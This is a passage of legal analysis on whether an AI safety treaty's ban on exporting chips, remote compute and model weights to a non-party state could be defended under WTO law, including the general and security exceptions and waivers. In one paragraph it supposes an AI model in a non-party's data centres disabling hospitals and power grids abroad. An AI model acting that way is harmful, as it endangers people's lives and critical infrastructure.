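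State N could also suggest that countries regulate dangerous training instead of restricting chips. The panel report on Malaysia's palm oil complaint, which the WTO published in 2024, gives the party some support against this argument. Malaysia had proposed that the EU rely on rules against deforestation. The panel replied that those rules could replace the EU's limits only if every country ran the same scheme. The panel was applying a different agreement, on technical standards, but the test of alternatives is similar. The party would find it harder to use this reply against a single State N willing to adopt strict rules.

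The EU still lost the palm oil cases. According to De Stefano (2026), in *The International Law Reading of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, the panels found the limits provisionally justified under paragraphs (b) and (g), but the limits failed the chapeau because the EU had not reviewed its data in time and had designed and run its certification system badly. AI rules could fail for the same reason, since data on AI goes out of date far faster than data on palm oil. A list of "advanced" chips that nobody has revised for three years would be easy to challenge. Fixing such faults can also take a long time. According to EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), the European Parliament had just objected to the amendments meant to fix the problem, more than two years after the panel report in the Malaysian case.

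In a dissent published with the WTO report, one member of the Malaysian panel found that the measure was also a disguised restriction on trade. State N would make the same accusation against the treaty, arguing that it is a cartel of AI producers presented as a safety measure.

### Is State N a country where different conditions prevail?

A party might argue from the chapeau's words "the same conditions" that State N's conditions are different because it refused to join. In the 2014 seal products case, the Appellate Body said that the relevant conditions are those connected with the measure's aim and with the rule the measure breaches. It added that a defendant who claims that conditions differ must prove it.

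Signing a treaty does not in itself make anyone safer. Suppose State N, a non-party, limits training runs by law, inspects its data centres and publishes the results, while one of the parties has ratified the treaty and done nothing since. The sample clause would allow chip exports to that party but ban them to State N, which would clearly be arbitrary discrimination. The experts of 1987 and the British official Fletcher made the same point about CFCs, and the *Shrimp* ruling supports them.

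The party's best answer is that membership brings verification. Treaty inspectors can enter a data centre in a party's territory but not one in State N, so the parties can't tell whether State N is well run or dangerous. Whether anyone can check is surely a condition connected with the aim. This argument is strong as long as the inspections among parties are real and State N has not been willing to accept equivalent ones, but the sample clause requires neither.

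Writers on carbon charges have argued that a treaty can help define the relevant conditions. *Securing compatibility of carbon border adjustments with the multilateral climate and trade* argues for exempting the poorest countries from such charges because climate agreements give them different responsibilities. But nearly every government has accepted those agreements. State N has not accepted the AI treaty, so a panel would be more reluctant to let the treaty's parties define State N's conditions.

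If a few chip-making countries wrote the treaty privately and then invited everyone else to sign, their conduct would resemble the US conduct faulted in the 1998 *Shrimp* ruling. Their case would be stronger if they invited State N to the talks, gave every country a similar time to adapt, and kept negotiating after the ban began. Governments facing a refusal should get reasons and a way to contest it. A customs territory that cannot join, as Taiwan could not join the Montreal Protocol, would also need some route to equal treatment.

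On these facts, State N should win against the sample clause. The clause has no exemption for non-parties with equivalent controls, sets out no procedure, and allows continued supply to parties that break the rules. A clause without these defects would have a respectable chance, though the party defending it would still have to prove its chain of evidence.

### The panel on the EU's carbon border charge

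A pending dispute may clarify some of this. Since 2026 the EU has charged importers of cement, steel, aluminium, fertiliser, electricity and hydrogen for the carbon emitted in making them, so that imports bear the same carbon cost as European goods. One aim is to prevent leakage. Interfax's *Russia request WTO panel to adjudicate carbon border adjustment mechanism dispute* (2026) reports that Russia considers the charge a breach of several GATT articles, including the most-favoured-nation rule and the ban on quantitative restrictions. The EU blocked Russia's first request for a panel in July but could not block the second, and WTO members set up the panel on 25 September 2026.

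Goods from Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland are exempt from the charge because those countries belong to the EU's carbon market or have linked their own to it. De Stefano thinks the exemptions breach the most-favoured-nation rule but that the EU can probably justify them, since countries without comparable carbon pricing are not in the same conditions. If the panel agrees, parties to an AI treaty could argue that countries inside a shared system of controls differ from those outside it. If the panel instead compares what each country does about carbon, regardless of formal links, State N would have a precedent for arguing that its own AI rules should count.

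Russia also challenges the EU's default values for emissions, which vary by country of origin. De Stefano regards these as the most doubtful part of the scheme. Negotiators of an AI treaty might want to use similar shortcuts, such as presuming that every buyer in a non-party country is a risk. A ruling on the default values would indicate how far a government may rely on presumptions about a country when it lacks data on a particular producer.

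Even a clear win for the EU would give only limited support to a ban on chip sales. The EU's charge restricts imports, and importers can still trade if they pay it, whereas the ban would stop State N from buying chips at any price. A panel could approve the charge as a moderate measure without saying anything useful about bans.

The panel might also not reach these points. The EU told the July meeting that it had effectively suspended its WTO obligations to Russia to protect its essential security interests. But it has since said that it wants an objective assessment of the charge and will take part in the proceedings, though it will deal only with the panel and not with Russia, according to EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia's request* (2026). This suggests that it intends to argue the merits. An investigation can take several months, according to dpa-AFX's *WTO prüft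 Russlands Vorwürfe gegen EU-Handelsregeln* (2026), but the panel on Indonesia's palm oil complaint, set up in late 2020, did not report until January 2025.

### Remote compute and model weights

If the ban on remote compute breaches the GATS, the party can turn to its Article XIV, which closely follows Article XX of the GATT. Paragraph (b) again covers measures necessary to protect life or health, but the GATS has no equivalent of Article XX(g) on natural resources. The chapeau refers to countries where "like conditions" prevail. Adjudicators apply rulings on either article to the other; for example, the Appellate Body drew on its GATS gambling decision in the Brazil tyres case. In the gambling case, the United States showed that its ban on remote betting was necessary to protect public morals, but it lost under the chapeau because it had not shown that the ban also applied to American companies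 taking remote bets on horse races.

A total ban on remote compute would be harder to justify than a ban on chips, because the party would have better alternatives to a ban. A chip shipped to State N is out of the party's reach, but a rented chip stays in the provider's data centre. The provider can check who the customer is, watch for signs of a large training run and cut the customer off. The party would have to explain why such monitoring is not enough, perhaps because customers can split a run among several providers.

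The argument is strongest for model weights. Nobody can recall a leaked copy, so State N would struggle to name an alternative to the ban that gives the same protection. The party can invoke GATT Article XX if weights count as a good, or GATS Article XIV if they count as a service. TRIPS has no general exception for protecting life, so the party would probably have to rely on the security exception against a claim about patents or licences.

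## Justifying the ban on security grounds

The sample clause would probably fail under the general exceptions because it discriminates arbitrarily against a well-run State N. Article XXI of the GATT, the security exception, contains no rule against such discrimination. But it covers only a short list of situations, which its drafters chose in 1947 with uranium, arms and war in mind. A civilian company training a dangerous model does not clearly fall under any of them.

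### What Article XXI permits

Three of the four grounds are in paragraph (b). It lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided that the action falls under one of these headings:

- (i) it relates to fissionable materials, such as enriched uranium, or to the materials they come from;
- (ii) it relates to traffic in "arms, ammunition and implements of war", or to traffic in other goods "carried on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment";
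- (iii) the member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The fourth ground, paragraph (c), protects action a member takes to meet its obligations under the United Nations Charter for maintaining international peace and security. Paragraph (a) is a rule about evidence that lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests.

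TRIPS Article 73 repeats this list almost word for word. GATS Article XIV *bis* differs slightly because it deals with services. Its military heading covers services that provision a military establishment, directly or indirectly, and does not mention arms.

A February 1947 draft of the planned trade charter listed the security and health exceptions together and applied the condition against arbitrary discrimination to both, according to the WTO panel report *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). That May, the United States proposed moving the security exceptions to the end of the charter so that they would apply to all of it. The condition remained attached to the general exceptions, including the one for health. A WTO panel confirmed in 2022 that the security exception in Article XXI(b) has no such condition. A party relying on it could therefore sell chips to its treaty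 partners and refuse State N without proving that conditions in State N are different.

The heading on fissionable materials would justify only a small part of the sample clause's ban. A party could perhaps invoke it to refuse computing power to a laboratory that simulates nuclear warheads, but not to State N's banks and hospitals. The drafters singled out no other dangerous technology in this way, so governments that wanted the same freedom for AI would have to amend the text.

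### How panels have applied the exception

According to the case note *United States—Origin Marking Requirement*, governments went almost seventy years without using the GATT or WTO dispute system to settle what the security exceptions mean. Ukraine ended this in 2016 with a complaint against Russia. After the conflict over Crimea began, Russia had restricted road and rail transit of Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that it alone could decide whether the security exception applied, and that the panel therefore had no jurisdiction.

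The panel disagreed, holding that the words "which it considers" let a member judge what is necessary, but that a panel must decide objectively whether one of the listed circumstances exists. An emergency in international relations generally means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes don't qualify, however serious, unless they give rise to defence or military interests or to interests in maintaining law and public order.

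A member that gets past this stage must still act in good faith. It has to describe its security interests well enough to show that they are genuine, and its measure must be at least a plausible way to protect them. The less the emergency resembles armed conflict, the more the member has to explain. When the panel asked Russia about the emergency, Russia offered only a hypothetical scenario and said it could not disclose more. The panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the conflict was public knowledge, and it ruled in Russia's favor.

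The next case arose after Saudi Arabia and several other countries cut ties with Qatar, which they accused of supporting terrorism. Saudi Arabia made it difficult or impossible for Qatari companies to enforce their intellectual property rights in Saudi courts. It also refused to prosecute a Saudi broadcaster that was pirating a Qatari network's programmes on a large scale. As Jaffe reports, the panel found that an emergency existed and excused the obstacles to going to court. But the panel saw no plausible connection between refusing to prosecute the broadcaster and protecting Saudis from terrorism, so Saudi Arabia lost on that point.

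Two sets of rulings followed in December 2022, both against the United States. In the first, China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged extra US duties on steel and aluminium. The United States justified the duties by the needs of its armed forces and critical infrastructure, but the panels held that general concerns about military supply did not amount to an emergency.

The second concerned an American rule that goods made in Hong Kong must carry the mark "China". The United States said it was responding to the erosion of democracy and human rights in Hong Kong, including the national security law that China adopted in 2020. The panel defined an emergency as a situation of the utmost gravity, "a breakdown or near-breakdown in the relations between states" or other participants in international relations. It found that the situation had not reached the "requisite gravity", according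 to a passage quoted in *U.S. Again Rejects WTO Ruling on National Security Grounds*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The panel left open whether an emergency has to involve defence or military interests. It also held that a member must say which heading of Article XXI(b) it relies on and prove that the heading applies.

| Dispute | Was there an emergency? | Result | Status of the report |
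|---|---|---|---|
| *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) | Yes | Justified | Adopted in April 2019 |
| *Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property* (2020) | Yes | Justified in part | Never adopted; Saudi Arabia appealed in 2020, and the two countries ended the dispute in 2022 |
| *US – Steel and Aluminium* (2022) | No | Not justified | Under appeal since January 2023 |
| *US – Origin Marking* (2022) | No | Not justified | Under appeal since January 2023 |

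WTO members have formally adopted only the Russian report. The American appeals cannot go forward while the Appellate Body has no members, and *Origin Marking Requirement*, from the Office of the US Trade Representative, lists the Hong Kong case as pending. The two rulings that took the strictest view of emergencies therefore have no binding force. A new panel would probably still study them closely, since they agree with the adopted report on who decides.

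### Chips as military supplies

No panel has yet applied the second heading, on arms and military supplies, although most governments seem to base their export controls on it. The parties to an AI treaty could use it in peacetime and would not have to show that anything grave had happened. In the Hong Kong case, the panel contrasted the first two headings, which describe areas of action, with the third, which requires a situation of a certain gravity. Jaffe infers that the test under the second heading would be less strict. But the heading covers only trade that has something to do with armed forces.

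*A Proposed Interpretation of GATT Article XXI (b) (ii)* (Ikeda, 2021) is the fullest attempt to work out the test. It interprets "implements of war" as things designed for war or mainly used in it. On this reading, a semiconductor built to a military specification is an implement of war, and a government may restrict it whoever the buyer is. A fast commercial chip falls instead under the "other goods" in the second half of the heading, which a government may restrict only to stop trade whose purpose is to supply a military. The chips in the sample clause are mostly commercial products, so a ban on trading them would have to meet this second test.

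Ikeda proposes three factors for applying it. The main one is how likely the banned sales are to reach a military establishment. A refusal to sell is easy to defend if the buyer is a wholesaler that regularly supplies a foreign military factory, but not if the buyer is a data centre for Netflix. The relevant assessment is the government's own when it imposed the ban, but a panel would compare that assessment with the measure's design and become suspicious if the real likelihood was plainly low.

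His other two factors can make up for a low likelihood. One is the item's military sensitivity and how few civilian uses it has. An advanced supercomputer might change the balance of power if an army obtained it, so a government could refuse to sell one on weaker evidence. The other is military tension. The negotiators in 1947 had in mind Australia's embargo on iron ore exports to Japan in the years before the Pacific War, when there was no emergency yet but good reason to worry.

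Ikeda thinks a complete ban with no screening of individual sales can be lawful, but is harder to defend because more of the blocked trade is likely to be innocent. He imagines two species of turtle, one endangered and one common, that customs officers can't tell apart. A country might reasonably ban exports of both. But if it normally exports 100,000 common turtles for every endangered one, it is hard to believe that the ban is meant to protect the endangered species.

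Jaffe applies this approach to the American controls on chips for China and thinks they would probably pass. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls, which suggests that even commercial chips end up supplying a military establishment. He is cautious about the American defence as a whole, rating its success somewhere between likely and a close call. As in the turtle example, a few documented military purchases do not show what share of the blocked trade was military.

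The argument is much weaker against State N than against China, which has a large military that wants these chips and tense relations with the United States. State N may be a friendly country with a small army, whose imports would go to cloud companies, universities and banks. The chips' military sensitivity helps the party's case, but they also have enormous civilian uses, and the sample clause bans every sale without case-by-case review.

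The treaty's purpose is a further obstacle. Ikeda reads "relating to" as "primarily aimed at", following the Appellate Body's reading of the same words in the conservation exception. An AI treaty is meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, and keeping chips from armies would be at most a side benefit. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have a stronger case because their trade rules are meant to keep chemicals out of weapons. Even they might have difficulty arguing that dye ingredients for an Egyptian textile firm are military supplies.

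Svetlicinii and Su (2024) reach a similar result by different reasoning in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*. They derive a "purpose test" from the second half of the heading and apply it at two stages. When a government puts an item on its control list, it need only show that the item has a possible military use. When it refuses a licence, it must show that it had reason, at the time of refusal, to think the particular shipment was probably meant for a military, directly or indirectly. AI chips would easily pass the first stage, but the sample clause would fail the second because nobody considers particular shipments under a flat ban.

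Svetlicinii and Su also conclude that the heading does not cover controls with non-military aims, such as protecting human rights, unless a military is committing the abuses. By the same reasoning, it would not cover a control meant to prevent accidents in civilian AI laboratories.

A party might reply that any powerful AI industry adds to a country's military strength in the long run. Negotiators considered a similar argument in 1947, when Australia proposed an exception for certain export bans that a member considered necessary to its "long term plans for defence or security". The American delegate objected that on this ground "you could restrict almost anything in the world", and Canada agreed. The negotiators compromised by adding the words "directly or indirectly". These words cover iron ore that passes through an ordinary smelter before reaching an army, but not everything that might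 one day strengthen a rival.

The purpose test may be easier to pass than its wording suggests, because paragraph (a) lets a government keep its intelligence secret. Svetlicinii and Su worry that a panel without access to that intelligence would rely on public information, and might accept proof that a product *could* have a military use instead of proof that it does. In the 1949 case, the United States said it had refused to license ball bearings declared to be for farm machinery because experts thought their size and precision suggested they were for aircraft. It would not name the goods it considered most strategic. The intended use is harder to infer from an order for AI chips than from one for ball bearings, since the same chip can run a weather forecast or a targeting system. A panel might respond by trusting the exporting government more, or by asking it for better evidence about the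 buyer.

For remote compute, the party would rely on the GATS version of the heading. But a ban on all customers looks less like a measure about military supply when a cloud provider could cut off only State N's defence ministry and its contractors. For model weights, the party has a better argument that they are likely to reach a military, because a single leaked copy could supply every army in the world. However, Ikeda does not count goods that reach a military by coincidence, so the party would need some evidence that a military was looking for the weights.

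### Can a lasting danger be an emergency?

Advanced AI might threaten many countries at once, and a party could argue that this is an emergency in international relations even if no army is involved. The panel in the Hong Kong case did not rule out non-military emergencies. The United States argued in that case that the term covers any dangerous situation in political or economic contact between nations that arises unexpectedly and needs urgent attention. A sudden jump in AI capabilities might fit that description.

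A technology's danger alone would probably not satisfy a panel that a ban was taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations", because an emergency of this kind concerns relations between states. A technology can be extremely dangerous while all governments are on good terms, with no breakdown or near-breakdown in relations. The words "in time of" also suggest a period that begins and ends. A treaty ban with no end date, adopted because a technology will be dangerous for the foreseeable future, looks more like ordinary regulation. The American steel duties had a similar weakness, since a country's need to secure metal for wartime is permanent.

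An AI incident could become an emergency, though. Suppose a model running in State N's data centres starts disabling hospitals and power grids abroad, and State N refuses to shut it down. Other governments recall their ambassadors and put their armed forces on alert. That would come close to the Russian and Saudi cases, and an immediate halt to chip sales would be a plausible response. The parties would not have to show that State N was to blame, because the panel in the Russian case held that it did not matter who was responsible for the emergency. But they could rely on this heading only while the crisis lasted.

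Friendly relations with State N do not completely rule out using the emergency heading. The text does not require the emergency to be between the country imposing the measure and the country it affects. When the United States proposed the wording, it particularly had in mind 1939 to 1941, when it had taken security measures because of a war it had not yet joined. So if the treaty's parties were close to war with a rival that was buying chips through State N, they could claim an emergency and restrict sales to State N as well.

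The parties would still need to show a plausible connection between the ban and the emergency. A ban on sales to State N's known resellers would have that connection, but a ban on sales to its universities might not. The Saudi case shows that a genuine emergency does not justify every measure a government takes during it. If State N has done nothing more than decline to sign the treaty, the parties cannot justify the ban under this heading.

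### What a Security Council resolution would change

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, including orders to cut off trade. If the Council ordered all states to stop supplying advanced chips to countries outside the AI treaty, paragraph (c) of Article XXI would protect a party that obeyed, because the party would be carrying out an obligation under the Charter. It would not need to prove that there was an emergency or that the buyer was military. Under Article 103 of the Charter, its duty to obey would also prevail over its duties under other treaties, including the WTO agreements.

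The AI treaty alone cannot bring the ban under paragraph (c), which covers obligations "under the United Nations Charter". A duty that states accept by signing another treaty is not a Charter obligation, even if the UN hosted the negotiations and the preamble refers to international peace. A General Assembly resolution supporting the treaty would not help either, since the Assembly can generally only recommend such measures. The same is probably true of a Security Council resolution that merely welcomed the treaty or urged states to join. Unlike paragraph (b), paragraph (c) does not contain the words "which it considers", so a panel could decide for itself whether a resolution required the ban.

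Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in 2004, is the obvious model. It requires all states to control exports of materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Svetlicinii and Su cite other scholars' suggestion that Japan could have used it under paragraph (c) to defend its export controls on South Korea. But although Resolution 1540 obliges states to have effective controls, it largely leaves the details to them. Japan could show that it had to control sensitive exports, but it would struggle to show that it had to tighten the rules for South Korea in particular.

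An AI resolution with similar wording would protect a licensing system but not a ban on all sales to non-parties. A party might also try to rely on the existing Resolution 1540, arguing that frontier models could help someone make a biological weapon. That argument could support controls on model weights and on some suspicious customers, but not a refusal to sell chips to anyone in State N.

Any of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a resolution. A resolution is therefore impossible if one of them stays outside the treaty and objects, which is when a trade ban would matter most. It is more realistic if all five have joined and the holdouts are smaller countries. It would then settle the WTO question almost completely against State N, which would also have lost any powerful allies.

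### Who decides whether the exception applies

The United States argues that panels should not carry out any of this analysis. As a third party in the Russian case, it argued that the panel had jurisdiction but could not decide the issue, because no legal criteria exist for judging what a country considers its security interests to be. When it was the defendant in the Hong Kong case, it made the same argument and discussed the merits of its defence only when the panel asked.

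In March 2026 the United States asked WTO members to adopt this view through an authoritative interpretation, which is a decision by the members on what a WTO text means. Each member would decide for itself both whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances existed. If a member invoked the exception, the panel would only record that fact in its report. The interpretation would cover the GATT, the GATS and TRIPS. The full proposal is in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*.

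Besides its legal arguments, the United States argued on practical grounds that security disputes drag a trade organisation into politics, and that litigating them is futile because no government will withdraw a measure it believes it needs for its security. The second point has some force, since the United States appealed both of its defeats, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described its response to the Hong Kong ruling as another rejection.

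An earlier American paper, from December 2024, offered affected countries the option of a non-violation complaint in return. This is a WTO claim for compensation when a measure, even a lawful one, upsets the benefits a member expected. State N could then seek some rebalancing for its lost chip supplies without a panel judging the parties' security. The blog asks whether the Trump administration still supports this idea, since the March proposal does not mention it.

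Every panel so far has rejected the American view and held that the exception is only partly self-judging. The panel in the Russian case reasoned that a member could otherwise escape its WTO obligations simply by declaring that it wished to, which would defeat the purpose of binding trade rules. The structure of Article XXI(b) supports this reading, because its list of permitted circumstances would do little to constrain members if each could decide for itself whether those circumstances existed. The article *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* also concludes that neither the text nor the context supports the American reading.

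The drafting history is awkward for the United States too. Its own 1946 draft charter would have allowed certain disputes over the security provisions to go to the International Court of Justice. In July 1947 its delegation argued over two versions of the exception. One covered action that a member "may consider to be necessary and to relate to" the listed subjects, which would have let the member judge both whether its action was necessary and whether it related to those subjects. The other kept the existing phrase "relating to". Delegates who wanted some outside review feared that other countries would abuse complete freedom to judge for themselves, and one preferred abandoning the charter to allowing such freedom. The final text says "which it considers necessary" and then "relating to", so it seems to let the member judge only whether its action is necessary.

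Other governments, including some that use export controls heavily, have mostly agreed with the panels that security claims can be reviewed. In the Russian case, China said the panel could review Russia's claim but urged extreme caution. Canada thought a member should have to give some evidence, though not much, and the EU wanted a member that withheld information to at least explain why. In the Saudi case, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Norway and Singapore favoured examining the alleged breaches before the security exception, as panels do with other exceptions, and only the United States objected.

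The United States submitted its proposal for discussion at and after the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. The EU has since cited its security interests against Russia in the carbon charge dispute, but still agreed to take part in the panel's work.

If members adopted the American interpretation, the parties to an AI treaty could invoke security to defend the sample clause for chips, remote compute and model weights. State N could likewise stop selling the parties minerals, components or anything else and call that a security measure, and no panel could examine the claim.

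## Using treaty-conflict rules, waivers and agreed interpretations

Neither the general exceptions nor the security exception fits the sample clause well, so its drafters may look for another legal defense. The ordinary rules on conflicting treaties would help them only against other parties to the AI treaty. To protect the clause against a challenge by State N, they would need a decision by the WTO's members. The most promising kind is a waiver, like the one members granted in 2003 for a ban on trading diamonds with outsiders.

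### Disputes between parties to the AI treaty

Suppose that, besides the sample clause, the AI treaty requires parties to stop supplying chips to any party caught hiding a large training run. A party cut off under this rule could complain that the others are breaching Article XI:1 of the GATT.

The others would have a good answer under general treaty law. Article 30 of the Vienna Convention covers successive treaties on the same subject. If two states have joined both treaties, the earlier one applies between them only where it is compatible with the later one. The AI treaty would be the later one, so it should prevail if a treaty on AI and a treaty on trade count as covering the same subject. Lawyers also commonly prefer a specific rule to a general one, and a rule about chips for cheating parties is more specific than a rule about all goods.

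Article 41 lets a group of states change a wider treaty among themselves if that treaty provides for it. If the treaty neither provides for the change nor prohibits it, they may still make it as long as it does not affect the other members' rights or obligations and does not undermine the purpose of the treaty as a whole. Cutting off a cheating party would probably meet both conditions, since it takes nothing from State N.

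WTO adjudicators have been unwilling to reason this way. In *Peru – Agricultural Products* (2015), Guatemala challenged Peruvian import duties that varied with world food prices. The two countries had signed a free trade agreement providing that Peru "may maintain its Price Range System" and that the agreement would prevail over WTO rules in any conflict. Peru argued that the two countries had thereby modified their WTO obligations to each other, as Article 41 allows.

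The WTO Appellate Body disagreed, holding that the WTO agreements' own provisions on amendments, waivers and regional trade agreements prevail over Article 41. Two members that want to depart from WTO rules between themselves must therefore use those provisions. For a free trade agreement, the main one is GATT Article XXIV, under which the AI treaty would not qualify because it would not create a free trade area.

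The Appellate Body did not strictly need to decide this, because it was unclear whether the agreement allowed duties that broke WTO rules. Peru had not ratified the agreement, which also confirmed both countries' existing WTO rights. Even so, *Peru--Agricultural Products* (2015), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, calls the passage very important and reads it as rejecting an argument that the legal scholar Joost Pauwelyn and others had made for applying Article 41. Critics of the ruling would let panels accept a clear modification as a defence if the trade agreement satisfies Article XXIV, but that would not help an AI treaty either.

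*Waiving WTO Rights in an FTA* (2014), an earlier post on the same blog, distinguishes agreeing to a measure from giving up the right to complain about it. Guatemala had agreed to the duties on at least some products, but it had hardly agreed never to ask for a WTO panel. The parties to an AI treaty could explicitly promise each other to accept its trade measures and not to challenge them at the WTO. These promises might not bind a panel, but they would make a complaint embarrassing, and parties that want the treaty to work have little reason to bring one.

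### Why the conflict rules don't help against State N

All of these arguments depend on the complaining country having joined the AI treaty. State N has not, so the WTO agreements remain the only relevant treaties between it and the parties.

Article 41 of the Vienna Convention doesn't help because it protects other members' rights, and the sample clause takes away State N's right under the GATT to buy chips without a discriminatory ban. The preference for specific rules doesn't help either, because it applies only when both rules bind the countries in dispute, and State N is not bound by the AI treaty. A party that obeys the AI treaty would therefore remain responsible to State N for breaching the GATT, as Article 30(5) expressly provides.

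Even if State N had signed the AI treaty without ratifying it, as Israel has done with the Chemical Weapons Convention, it would not have consented to the trade ban.

### Using the AI treaty to interpret WTO law

A more modest argument is that the panel should read the GATT's own words in light of the AI treaty. Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take into account "any relevant rules of international law applicable in the relations between the parties". It does not specify whether "the parties" are the countries in the dispute or all the countries bound by the treaty being interpreted.

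In *EC – Biotech* (2006), the United States, Canada and Argentina complained about European delays in approving genetically modified crops. The European Communities relied partly on the Cartagena Protocol on biosafety, which none of the three had ratified. The WTO panel held that "parties" means all WTO members, and that it therefore had no duty to take the protocol into account. It did not decide what would happen if every country in a dispute had joined the other treaty.

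A study group of the UN's International Law Commission criticised this reading in the same year. Hardly any treaty has exactly the WTO's membership, so the panel's test would exclude almost all of them. It would also, oddly, isolate WTO law further from the rest of international law each time the WTO gained a member. Separate customs territories make the problem worse, because they cannot join most treaties in their own right. The study group preferred to ask whether both countries in the dispute had joined the other treaty.

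The criticism is persuasive, but it does not help a party facing State N, which has not joined the AI treaty and so fails the narrower test as well. The WTO Appellate Body left the meaning of "parties" open in the Peruvian case. But it doubted that a trade agreement between two members could show what all WTO members intended, since WTO rules might then mean different things for different members.

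It also set two limits that would apply even if State N had joined. First, an outside rule is "relevant" only if it concerns the same subject as the words being interpreted. Second, interpretation cannot reverse the meaning of those words. The Appellate Body refused to accept Peru's reading of "shall not maintain" as "may maintain". For the same reason, a party to the AI treaty could not persuade a panel that "no prohibitions" in Article XI:1 means "no prohibitions except on chips for non-parties".

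The treaty would be more useful as evidence of what WTO terms mean. In *US – Shrimp*, the Appellate Body considered whether "exhaustible natural resources" includes living animals or only things like minerals. It looked at how governments used similar terms in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the Convention on Biological Diversity, although the United States had ratified neither. It also relied on CITES, which lists all seven species of sea turtle as threatened with extinction. The panel in *EC – Biotech* also accepted this use, comparing other treaties to dictionaries. State N's consent doesn't matter here, because using the treaty as evidence doesn't bind State N to it.

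A party could cite the AI treaty in this way to show that many governments regard frontier training as a danger to human life, which would support its defence under Article XX(b). The weight of this evidence would depend on who had joined. Ratification by 120 countries, most of them buyers of chips, would be much stronger evidence than ratification by ten chip exporters, which would look more like an agreement among sellers. New Zealand's 2002 paper for the WTO quotes a similar OECD remark about the Basel Convention. The OECD thought it unclear how closely a panel would examine whether a measure taken under that treaty met the requirements of Article XX, since the treaty reflected the views of the international community. State N could also use the AI treaty as evidence, for example by pointing to inspection methods that the parties accept from one another.

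### Attempts to settle the question for environmental treaties

Governments knew about this problem before the WTO existed and have tried to solve it by negotiation. The WTO's Committee on Trade and Environment began work in 1995 with the relationship between trade rules and environmental treaties on its agenda. Members discussed amending Article XX and agreeing on guidelines, but the committee's 1996 report to ministers recommended no change to the rules.

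Ministers tried again at Doha in 2001. In paragraph 31(i) of their declaration, they agreed to negotiate on how WTO rules relate to "specific trade obligations" in environmental treaties. But they limited the talks to how those rules apply among parties to the treaty in question, and added that the talks must not prejudice the WTO rights of any member outside it. The talks therefore covered treaty parties, the countries least likely to sue each other, and excluded the case of State N. Many governments had their own interests to protect as non-parties. The United States, for instance, had signed the Basel Convention but not ratified it.

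Even this narrow mandate produced no agreement. New Zealand's paper shows that delegations were still arguing in 2002 about what counted as a "multilateral environmental agreement" or a "specific trade obligation". In 2003, the WTO secretariat updated its survey of 14 treaties for the talks and added a table comparing each treaty's membership with the WTO's. The negotiations later stalled with the rest of the Doha Round.

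The United States, Canada and Mexico had already agreed to something similar in Article 104 of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994. If NAFTA conflicted with a specific trade obligation in CITES, the Montreal Protocol, the Basel Convention (once all three countries had joined it) or either of two bilateral agreements, that obligation prevailed. A country that could meet the obligation in several equally effective and reasonably available ways had to choose the one least inconsistent with NAFTA. The three countries could add other treaties to the list by written agreement.

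The list in NAFTA's Article 104 is a good model because it avoids the disputes over definitions that delayed the Doha talks. But Article 104 displaced only NAFTA's rules, and only among its three members. Parties to an AI treaty could add a similar clause to their own trade agreements, including any with State N if it agreed. If they instead put a savings clause in the AI treaty to preserve their WTO obligations, WTO rules would prevail over the ban under Article 30(2) of the Vienna Convention.

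### The waiver for conflict diamonds

A waiver is a decision by WTO members to suspend an obligation for a stated purpose and period. It can bind State N against its will because State N accepted the rules for granting waivers when it joined the WTO. The treaty's parties would therefore not be imposing their own treaty on an outsider.

The main precedent concerns the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme for rough diamonds that began in 2003. Participants certify that their exports contain no rough diamonds that rebel groups sold to pay for wars, and they refuse to trade rough diamonds with non-participants. This refusal works like a non-party trade clause, although governments set up the scheme without a formal treaty.

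Rediff (2003), an Indian news site, reported that eleven WTO members, including the United States, Japan, Israel and Sierra Leone, had asked for a waiver to give their national measures legal certainty. The WTO's council on trade in goods recommended the waiver in February 2003, and the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, adopted it on 15 May. According to the White House's *Waiver Concerning the Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003), the decision waived Articles I:1, XI:1 and XIII:1 of the GATT, the same three articles that the sample clause probably breaches. The waiver applied retroactively from 1 January 2003 and covered measures that were consistent with the scheme and necessary to prohibit trade in rough diamonds with non-participants. Any other WTO member could gain the same protection by notifying the WTO.

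Congress provided that the American law on conflict diamonds would take effect only when the president certified that a WTO waiver or a binding UN Security Council decision was in force, and would continue only while one of them remained in force. A party to an AI treaty could write its chip ban the same way. This would greatly reduce the risk of a successful WTO complaint, but it would also give countries outside the treaty control over when the ban starts and whether it continues.

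WTO members renewed the diamond waiver in 2006, 2012 and 2018, for six years each time, according to two lists by the WTO secretariat, *Waivers 1995* (2016) and *Waivers* (2019). The 2012 renewal named 23 members and the 2018 renewal 28, including Taiwan. China takes part in the Kimberley Process but is on neither list, so it would have to rely on the GATT's exceptions if another member complained.

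The 2018 renewal of the waiver ran until the end of 2024. The Government of Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024) records that a request for another extension was on the General Council's agenda that December. The EU still cited the waiver in February 2025, when it revised its entry in the WTO's database of trade restrictions, *European Union #229 (v.4)* (2024). This suggests, but doesn't prove, that members granted the extension.

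The waiver covers only trade with non-participants, not the certificates participants demand from one another. Its sponsors seem to have assumed that participants could settle the certificate requirements among themselves. That assumption looks less safe after the ruling on Peru's duties, but no participant has much reason to complain.

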